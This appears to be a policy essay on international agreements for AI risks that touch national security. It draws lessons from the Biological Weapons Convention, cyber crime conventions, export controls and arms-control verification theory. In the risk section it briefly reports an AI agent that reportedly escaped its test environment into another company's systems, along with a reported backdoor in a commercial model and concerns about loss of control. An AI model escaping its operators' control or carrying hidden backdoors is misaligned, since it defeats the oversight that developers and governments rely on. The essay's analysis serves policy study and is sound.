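# International agreements on AI risks that are partly national security matters: what the biological weapons and cybersecurity regimes show

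## AI risks, national security and the two existing regimes

Some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) reach every country, whoever built the system. A model that helps someone break into hospital networks or make a pathogen endangers people far from the company that trained it, as would a very capable system that escaped its operators' control. Governments usually respond to such dangers by seeking an international agreement. Agreement on AI is difficult because governments also use the technology for defence and intelligence, the parts of the state they least like outsiders to see.

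States have faced a similar difficulty with biological weapons and cybersecurity for decades. Nearly all states have renounced biological weapons, although the science behind them is also used to develop vaccines. States also cooperate against cybercrime while their intelligence services break into one another's networks.

### One model, many users

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, a definition broad enough to include trucks and radios. AI stands out because it needs so little change to move from one use to another. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on vast amounts of text, code and images. The same trained model can be used for many tasks, depending on the instructions users type and the data and tools they connect to it.

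A software company might ask an AI model to look for flaws in a widely used program so that it can repair them. An academic might make the same request to publish a paper, a criminal to steal, and an intelligence service to get into a foreign ministry's network and stay there unnoticed. The work is much the same in all four cases until the model finds the flaw. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they can monitor their own servers for abuse. Those safeguards are weaker against someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose file the developer has published, because that person can retrain it not to refuse.

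AI data centres are no easier to classify as civilian or military. Each holds thousands of specialised chips that do the same arithmetic whatever the purpose, and its operator can rent them to a chatbot company one month and a defence ministry the next. Military and civilian customers also share suppliers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and also sell to businesses and the public.

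Biotechnology is in a similar position. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, Giordano (2025) calls it a pillar of innovation strategy, public health and economic competitiveness. Giordano suspects that where the manufacture of biological products is closely coupled with defence against biological attack, states may prefer rules that are "strong on rhetoric but weak on intrusive transparency". This is one writer's judgement, but states could plausibly be tempted by similar rules for AI, where development and defence are at least as closely coupled.

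### Four groups of risk

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes structuring talks between China and the United States around three categories of AI risk from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks, such as effects on children and employment. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

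For an agreement that needs defence ministries' approval, the list should leave out jobs and childhood, which raise few military questions. It should add the armed forces' own use of AI and the fear that a rival is pulling ahead, which both raise many. The relevant risks are then misuse by private actors, accidents and loss of control, military use, and one state's fear of another's lead.

Misuse by private actors means criminals, terrorists or lone individuals using AI to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. The biological risk has become less hypothetical. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily bulletin from CBW Events, records that in August 2026 Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, who chairs talks on strengthening the ban on biological weapons, drew delegates' attention to recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any previously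 seen in nature. On 7 December UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same group that AI and other advances make it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) in The Brussels Times.

It takes more than a virus design to make a weapon. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), an introductory booklet from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that some experts see considerable hurdles to turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it, particularly for non-state groups. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the experts' point probably holds up better for production and dispersal, which take laboratory skill and equipment, than for design.

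Private misuse is only partly a national security matter, because police forces, health agencies and companies do much of the work against it. Xiao sees it as the clearest opening for early cooperation between Beijing and Washington. Biological and cyber misuse differ, however, in what governments might have to give up under an agreement. Nearly every state has renounced biological weapons, so a government that agrees to keep AI from helping terrorists make them gives up nothing it openly wants. But many governments run hacking operations, and they would like to keep AI that finds software flaws for their own agencies while denying it to criminals.

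Accidents and loss of control begin as engineering failures. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) does something its operators did not intend, and they may be unable to stop it quickly. Xiao cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it, so part of the remedy came from a rival country.

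Such a failure becomes a security matter once another state has to interpret it. Xiao worries that a false warning or an unintended cyber action would look like a deliberate attack. That state might have little time and information to tell the difference, and might retaliate.

Military use includes AI that picks out targets, steers weapons, sifts intercepted messages or plans operations. These uses are entirely matters of national security, and governments will guard them as such. They also complicate agreements about the other risks, because the armed forces may run the models and data centres that those agreements would cover. A state could sincerely want to keep terrorists away from a model and still refuse to let foreign inspectors near the servers where its air force runs that model.

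One state's fear that another will soon have a decisive advantage in AI can do damage even if no AI system fails or falls into the wrong hands. Xiao, who writes from one of the two capitals concerned, gives examples from 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, a debate grew in Washington over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from US models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. This fear is entirely a national security matter, but it also affects how states deal with other AI risks, because a proposed limit can look like a way to hold back whichever state would gain most without it.

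In May 2026, however, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The last official one was in May 2024. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that Xiao reads as placing AI safety firmly within a national security framework. This may help the chances of an agreement by drawing senior leaders' attention to the subject, but it may also hurt them by moving the subject towards officials whose job is to keep secrets.

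### What states can promise and check

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. A political commitment is a public promise between states that is not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may damage its reputation and lose goodwill.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. A state can collect some of that evidence without the other side's help through national technical means, which are its own monitoring tools, such as satellites. Satellite images work well for counting missile silos. They can also reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing or what is growing in a fermenter inside a factory.

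A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a data exchange or hotline, meant to reduce mistrust or miscalculation. Xiao, for example, suggests that China and the United States designate emergency contact points for AI incidents. Such measures require much less of a government than inspections do, but they also provide much less evidence of what it is doing.

### Biological weapons: a ban without an inspectorate

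The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else acquire them. Membership is nearly universal, at 189 states according to both the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2025) and The Brussels Times in December 2026. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190, but the UN counts Comoros as the 188th member and only Kiribati has joined since, which makes 189. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither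 signed nor ratified.

No international organisation checks whether members comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention stopped in 2001. In 1986, members agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants as a confidence-building measure. As of September 2025, the record for a single year was 113 reports, so about two in five members sent nothing even in the best year.

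The Biological Weapons Convention has a very small staff. In 2022 its members decided to enlarge the Implementation Support Unit, in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, from three people to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of the unit's officers and an intern, so the actual number may be slightly higher. The annual budget was just over $2.1 million in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and almost two-thirds of the members paid less than $1,000 a year towards it. None of the money comes from the UN's regular budget, according to the office's *Financial Matters*.

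The chemical weapons ban, unlike the BWC, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs roughly 500 people. Its budget for 2026 is €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025), about forty times the BWC's. Verification takes €33.2 million of that, and the OPCW plans 210 inspections under the article that covers the chemical industry. A special fund for the organisation's own cyber and building security receives €1.75 million, nearly as much as the BWC's entire budget.

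The BWC has not clearly failed. CBW Events acknowledges that the convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. How much credit it deserves is hard to say, because such weapons are also difficult to make and use. Other instruments also help. SIPRI lists the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of these weapons in war; the export controls of the Australia Group; a UN mechanism for investigating alleged use; and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

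The members are slowly trying to strengthen the convention. A working group has met since 2023 and is due to send recommendations to a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) sets out the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification. Decisions require consensus, which can block even routine business. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members could not agree on a programme of work.

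### Cybersecurity: norms, crime conventions and export controls

No arms treaty covers cybersecurity, so none stops a government from hacking another state's foreign ministry, even while the two cooperate against criminal hackers. At the United Nations, states have agreed on voluntary peacetime norms, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure. The binding agreements mainly deal with crime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which countries outside Europe may also join, requires its parties to outlaw offences such as illegal access to computers and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention with similar aims in December 2024. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added certain hacking software to their lists, but the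 arrangement is not legally binding and China is not a member.

### The decisions a drafter would face

Whether states can bind themselves on AI risks that are partly matters of national security depends on a series of decisions, which someone drafting an agreement would face in roughly this order. First, there has to be a bargain, a binding limit that rival states could each accept. Then the drafter has to define which systems and activities the agreement covers. Defence ministries will ask for a national security exemption, a clause that excludes defence or security activities, and its wording may determine how much the agreement still covers.

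It makes much sense to choose a legal form, whether a treaty, a political commitment or cooperation in criminal law, only after that. States then need a way to check compliance. The biological weapons talks produced years of work on how to inspect sites that hold legitimate secrets, but AI chips and data centres raise different technical questions. States also need ways to warn one another of incidents and to respond to suspected violations. Finally, they have to bring the states that matter into the agreement, keep them in, and update the rules as the technology changes.

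## Testing whether rival states could accept a binding limit

Before drafting an agreement, a drafter has to find out whether rival governments would sign it and then comply with it. Shared benefits are not enough to ensure this. States have often rejected limits that would have saved both sides a great deal of money, and much of the reason seems to be what inspectors see while checking compliance.

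### Why states pass up deals that would help both

If two rival states that spend heavily to match each other's military strength both halved their spending, they would still be evenly matched, and richer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and ask why states so rarely agree to spend less.

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the obvious explanation for why rival states reject binding limits, is incomplete, because a state that is keeping its promise can prove it by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other. A fuller explanation must also show why states refuse that access.

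Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal must be transparent enough that cheating would not be worthwhile (the transparency requirement), but the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

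### The model

Coe and Vaynman turn this argument into a game between two states, A and B. B could build a new weapon, and A wants to stop it. (Coe and Vaynman get similar results in an online appendix when both sides can arm.) In each round, the two states divide disputed benefits worth 1. Both value the next round at δ times the present one, where δ is a little below 1, so all the rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ).

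In each round, A can offer B a share or act against it through war, limited strikes, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to try to arm. Trying lowers B's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone can see a success. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. A's spies and satellites keep τ above zero even without B's help, and inspections raise it.

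Under a deal, B gives up arming and A gives B a better share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. Let x and y be what A and B can expect after that, and let N be what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon. The surplus, S, is what the two states would lose between them if the deal collapsed, so S = 1/(1 − δ) − x − y. In this simplified notation, a deal without inspections is possible (Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2) if and only if:

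δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − y) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds times what B would gain from the weapon, minus what B gives up by trying. The left-hand side is the most B can lose by cheating, which is the surplus times the chance that A finds out. If A's own intelligence is good enough, the condition holds and nobody has to admit inspectors.

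A deal with inspections (Proposition 3) has to meet the same condition, now with a higher τ. But A may have learned enough to do better in a conflict than before. If that makes fighting A's best response, x and y become the values of a conflict that starts while B's doors are still open, so x rises and y falls. B also has another way to break the deal, which is to expel the inspectors and arm openly. That gives a further condition, slightly rearranged here:

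x + λN + (1 − λ)z − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here, z is what B would get with no deal. On the left, x is what A could gain by exploiting its new knowledge, and the other terms are what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming. If these gains add up to more than the total the two states can share, at least one of them will prefer to break the deal.

### An example with numbers

To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose δ is 0.9, so A and B have 10 to share in total. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2. A conflict today would leave A with 5 and B with 4, destroying the remaining 1. If B had the new weapon, it could expect 8.

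Without a deal, A would expect only about 4.9 if it tolerated B's attempts to arm. It does slightly better by acting at once, so both states end up in a conflict or an arms race that wastes 1, which is the surplus a deal could save.

If A relies on its own intelligence, B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.62. The most B can lose is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), where τ is the probability of detection. For this loss to match the temptation, τ must be at least 0.61. If A's satellites and spies provide a detection probability of only 0.2, no deal is possible without inspections.

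Now suppose B admits inspectors, and what they learn moves s × (τ − 0.2) of conflict value from B to A. The larger s is, the more the inspectors learn about how to defeat B, beyond whether it is complying.

| Value of s | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Levels that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | No limit | 0.61 and above |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
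| 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | None |

When s is 1, inspections thorough enough to deter B would also tempt A to attack. No level of inspection works once s exceeds about 0.64. Negotiators can therefore look for inspections that reveal less, or wait for better satellites, since A would not need inspectors if it could reach 0.61 by itself.

The example also shows when another common explanation could hold, that states refuse limits on a technology because they expect a large advantage from getting it first. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal no other secrets, some level of monitoring will support a deal however great the temptation to cheat. But they assume that each round is short, so neither side can arm much before the other reacts. If B's chance of success in a single round rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the temptation grows to 0.98, but B can lose at most 0.9 even if A is certain to detect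 an attempt, so no level of monitoring can support a deal.

So a first-mover advantage can block a deal if it arrives faster than the other side can respond. A government that believed a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, and that its rival would need those months to notice and catch up, would have good reason to refuse a limit even with excellent inspections. This belief alone can block a deal, whether or not AI really offers such a lead.

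### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

The trade-off was severe in Iraq. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and only very intrusive inspections could have provided it. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its biological one, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

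The United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved palaces or Special Security Office sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and senior officials discuss whether an inspection request would endanger the regime.

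Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the war would not have happened. This is hard to prove, because Iraq intended to restart the programmes. But the case shows that a state can refuse inspectors for reasons other than cheating. A government that keeps foreign inspectors out of a data centre might be hiding a forbidden AI project or protecting intelligence work that the agreement allows.

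Iraq's experience also weakens the case for a popular remedy, which is to have a neutral body carry out inspections and report only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and that did not keep American intelligence out of the inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the Washington and London naval treaties. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so checking limits on air forces and armies would have required inspectors. Inspectors can expose a state's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Britain did not want them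 because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was counting on British protection.

The Cold War offers closer comparisons, because the superpowers sometimes failed to agree and later succeeded on nearly the same subject. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too, because they might have revealed details of American warheads. The SALT I agreement of 1972 left out inspections and limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count.

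Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site, at any time, and then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators later settled on narrower checks. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from outside. A sensor at the factory could show whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's design. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections to inspections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

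In terms of the model, the sensor kept τ high while reducing s. This is the most encouraging of these cases for AI because it shows that engineers can sometimes change the trade-off. But the INF negotiators only needed a way to tell apart two known types of missile leaving one factory, whereas an AI inspector might have to work out what thousands of chips are doing.

Coe and Vaynman also found that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all government-owned sites under a future chemical weapons treaty. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed it, partly because they did not want to make proposals that the United States could not accept. A government's offer of AI inspections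 should therefore count for little until its own defence and intelligence agencies have agreed to accept them.

These cases fit the theory well but are limited as evidence. Coe and Vaynman chose them to differ in period, weapons and states, rather than at random from all possible deals. They also already knew how the talks had ended when they judged how severe officials thought the trade-off was. Other motives were usually present too. For example, the Soviet Union opposed the 1964 freeze partly because it would have locked in an American lead in numbers, a reason unrelated to inspections.

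Many historians would point to domestic politics instead, because hawks in Washington or Moscow could block agreements. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely cheating was and how much it would matter. If inspections had been harmless, negotiators could have satisfied the hawks by adding more of them. This is a good answer for hawks who worry about cheating, but it is less convincing for hawks who oppose any limit or for an industry that profits from the race.

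### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies seem to make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily observers can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how developers build it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. The second, integration, is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

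If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors need to see more before they can rule out cheating. In the model, this poor distinguishability lowers the τ that A can achieve from outside. If a technology is highly integrated, meaning that it is used widely, what inspectors see is more likely to include a secret about something else, which raises s.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed over time. For instance, military and commercial drones became harder to tell apart after the United States began licensing commercial ones in 2006. Counting such changes separately gives 29 episodes.

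| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for limits. 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Limits possible if inspections are restricted or unnecessary. 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits possible with intrusive inspections over a narrow range. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | Worst prospects, a "dead zone". 5 episodes |

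Nuclear technology shows why states may accept inspections of a technology with few uses, even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Many states have therefore tolerated intrusive inspections.

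The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Companies test their own networks with much the same tools that attackers use to break into them. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996, after which Russia repeatedly proposed cyberspace disarmament treaties at the United Nations and the United States consistently opposed them.

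The BWC is the only arms control agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe explain this exception partly by what the United States believed. It saw little military value in biological weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat, so a treaty without inspections looked safe. The Soviet Union saw more value in the weapons and invested heavily in them despite the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better, though that would have meant giving up the rule against these weapons that nearly every state now accepts.

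This suggests that states could agree to renounce AI uses that neither side wants, even without inspections, but that they should be careful about assuming what the other side wants.

Biotechnology also exposes a weakness in the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemicals among the technologies that states can limit with inspections, and biotechnology in the dead zone. They based this on which industry's objections carried more weight. Chemical firms were already used to regulation and had fewer valuable secrets left, while biotechnology firms had many discoveries to protect and strongly resisted inspections. That is a sensible reading of the history, but the scores alone did not predict the difference. Vaynman and Volpe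 themselves rate the case as only moderate support for the theory.

Another explanation, from Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, is that technologies that cause direct physical destruction have held leaders' attention and sometimes led to binding treaties, while cyber threats have mostly produced voluntary measures. This may help explain why there is a biological weapons treaty but no cyber treaty. It fits anti-satellite weapons less well. They are plainly destructive, but American and Soviet talks on limiting them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much about other systems.

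### Where frontier AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because civilian and military systems will look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and such inspections would reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They suggest that states limit observable uses of such technologies rather than their development or possession. The drawback is that other states would discover a violation only after the harm had begun.

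This is a forecast rather than a result from the dataset, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that are not themselves weapons or weapon platforms, including components, production methods and anything that merely improves other weapons. They did quickly score a few of the excluded technologies, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

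The dataset excludes semiconductors and engines because no arms control treaty limits them, and including them would have made the theory look more successful than it was. States had little to gain by jointly giving up such useful things and may never have wanted a limit. A frontier model resembles a computer chip in its range of uses, but it may also pose dangers that frighten the state that owns it. The dataset contains no technology with both features.

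Whether a bargain exists could therefore depend on how much governments fear AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the country developing powerful AI keeps much of the benefit, while the risk of catastrophe spreads across humanity. A government that thinks the risk is fairly low may race ahead even if all governments would have done better by holding back. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a government expects to gain little from a deal, so it loses little by breaking one. Better evidence about AI's dangers might help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

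Whether rival states could accept a binding limit also depends on which part of AI it covers. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) examines the inputs to a general-purpose model, its abilities, the products built on it, and its deployment. Hickey finds civilian and military uses hard to separate at every stage, but considers computing power the most promising input for telling them apart.

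Computing power has the advantage of being physical. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, the computing behind frontier AI "sits uneasily between the cases" of nuclear technology and biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and biological work can be small and easy to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips in one cluster, so the equipment is easier to find, though the purpose of the work is still hard to determine.

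A limit might not need to distinguish civilian from military uses. In a footnote on the interwar talks, Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would not have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, and spies might have been enough to catch a violation. But the economy would have had to do without tractors and lorries. Similarly, under a cap on all very large training runs, inspectors would not have to determine whether an AI model was meant for medicine or war. The cap would still sacrifice any civilian benefits of the AI models it prevented, a loss that Coe and Vaynman's own model leaves out.

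*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a related argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a limit on developing superintelligence is promising because states could keep the clusters that train such systems apart from the computers that run military AI. Inspectors could then visit a training site without gaining access to military computers. In the model this would lower s, much as the INF sensor did.

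The proposal depends on armed forces and their suppliers agreeing to separate facilities, which would be expensive because both now rent from the same companies. It also does not reduce B's temptation to break the limit. If governments expect superintelligence to be decisive, a limit will seem urgent to them, but N will also be very large and breaking the limit will be tempting. Inspectors would then need a very high chance of catching a violation early.

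Limits on military AI itself look harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that verification would probably be harder than for the BWC, because software is intangible, changes fast and passes through complex supply chains. An inspector would need to look inside the weapons or the systems that direct them, which is what the owner most wants to hide. That kind of agreement seems to fall in the dead zone.

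Some opponents of an agreement worry more about who would gain than about inspections. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, published an essay arguing that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. The essay also predicts that American firms would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not.

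Who gains from a limit depends on its terms. A freeze that both sides kept would preserve the leader's advantage, which is partly why the Soviet Union opposed one in 1964. A limit helps the follower most if the follower can cheat. Unequal compliance is a serious worry, but it is a reason to insist on inspections. American officials raised the same worry about the closed Soviet Union and responded by demanding more access.

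Governments may also hesitate because nobody knows what AI will do in five years, and giving up part of it may feel reckless. Vaynman and Volpe reply that states can write flexible agreements, and that states have also failed to limit some technologies they understood well. Both points are fair, but AI changes much faster than missiles did, and a government may doubt that negotiators could revise the rules in time.

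### When political change opens the way

A technology's properties usually change slowly, so they don't explain why rivals can spend years refusing a deal and then sign one within months. Vaynman (2026) examines this timing in *Enemies in Agreement* and counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states.

Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a state can make an agreement more likely. New leaders, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest leave other governments less sure of how that state will behave. A government that was 90% certain its rival would cheat may now think the odds are closer to even. It still does not trust the rival, but the possible gain is now worth the risk if the agreement includes strong monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". The opposite case is "hedging", in which states that used to rely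 on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and write it down, usually with lighter checks such as self-reporting.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's opening example of how doubt can help. At a meeting with Ronald Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. The two sides signed the treaty that December.

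Coe and Vaynman also explain the INF Treaty as the result of less revealing inspections. The political change and the new inspection procedures came at the same time, so both explanations may be right, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Vaynman's claim is also about averages, so it does not predict that any particular change of leader will produce a treaty.

Both explanations matter for AI. Upheaval in Washington or Beijing might make a government willing to risk an agreement with its rival, but it would not reduce how much an inspection of a data centre could reveal. If the inspectors' methods still exposed too much, the two governments would have to develop better ones while the opportunity lasted. The INF negotiators took about two years to develop theirs, for missiles that both sides already knew how to build.

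## Defining what the agreement covers

Governments that want a limit have to define what it covers. The biological weapons ban does this by purpose, export controls by listing items, and the UN's cyber norms by naming targets that are off limits. Many AI proposals instead set a measurable threshold, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. The choice affects how soon the rule goes out of date and how much defence work it covers.

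### Banning a purpose

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for ...". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. This is a general purpose criterion, which bans items according to their purpose rather than a fixed list. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne, because nobody needs that much for a vaccine.

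Genetic engineering was just beginning when the convention opened for signature, so the drafters could not have listed the organisms it would make possible. But in 1986 the members confirmed, without having to amend the text, that the ban covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones. Article I applies in the same way to the AI-designed viruses that delegates discussed in August 2026, because the ban depends on why someone makes a virus, regardless of who or what designed it.

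The drawback is that two laboratories can do identical work, one legally and the other not. The word "protective" is hard to apply because preparing for an attack can involve making what an attacker would make. Article I also bans developing weapons but does not mention research or define where research ends and development begins.

In September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that tested these limits. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, to learn how well it would spread its contents. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy and used it to make a harmless stand-in for anthrax, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check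 whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The Bush administration maintained that all three projects were defensive and legal. Officials had disagreed about whether the bomb was legal, because Article I bans weapons designed to spread germs and has no exception for defensive tests of them. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual reports to other members. Nothing suggests that it wanted a biological arsenal. But if American inspectors had found a germ bomb and a hidden factory in another country, they would probably have suspected that country of wanting one.

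AI developers already do work that is ambiguous in the same way. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without, so that researchers can measure how much the model improves the novices' success. The purpose is protective, as it was in Nevada, but an outsider who saw only the activity could easily misread it.

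A purpose rule is also hard to apply to AI. BWC members can sometimes infer a purpose from the type and quantity of an agent, but they can't infer one from a general-purpose model, which always has some peaceful justification. The rule would work better for anything with a narrower function, such as a model retrained specifically to design pathogens.

### Listing items

With a list, exporters and customs officers know in advance what needs permission, and nobody has to prove intent. This works best for objects with a stable physical description, which software lacks. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* notes that no definition of a "cyber weapon" is generally accepted, partly because many tools become weapons only when someone uses them in a particular way.

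In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to define "intrusion software". European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members wanted to require export licences for such sales. Under their definition, the software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it also had to either extract or change data or make a program run someone else's instructions. The control covered systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

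Security researchers objected that the definition covered much of their work. To convince a company that a flaw in its product is serious, a researcher often writes a short program that exploits the flaw. The program makes the product run instructions from outside, as in the definition, and an explanation of how it works could count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. A researcher who wanted to send that explanation to a company abroad might have to wait for a licence while criminals could still exploit the flaw. Firms that break into their clients' networks to test them had similar worries about their tools.

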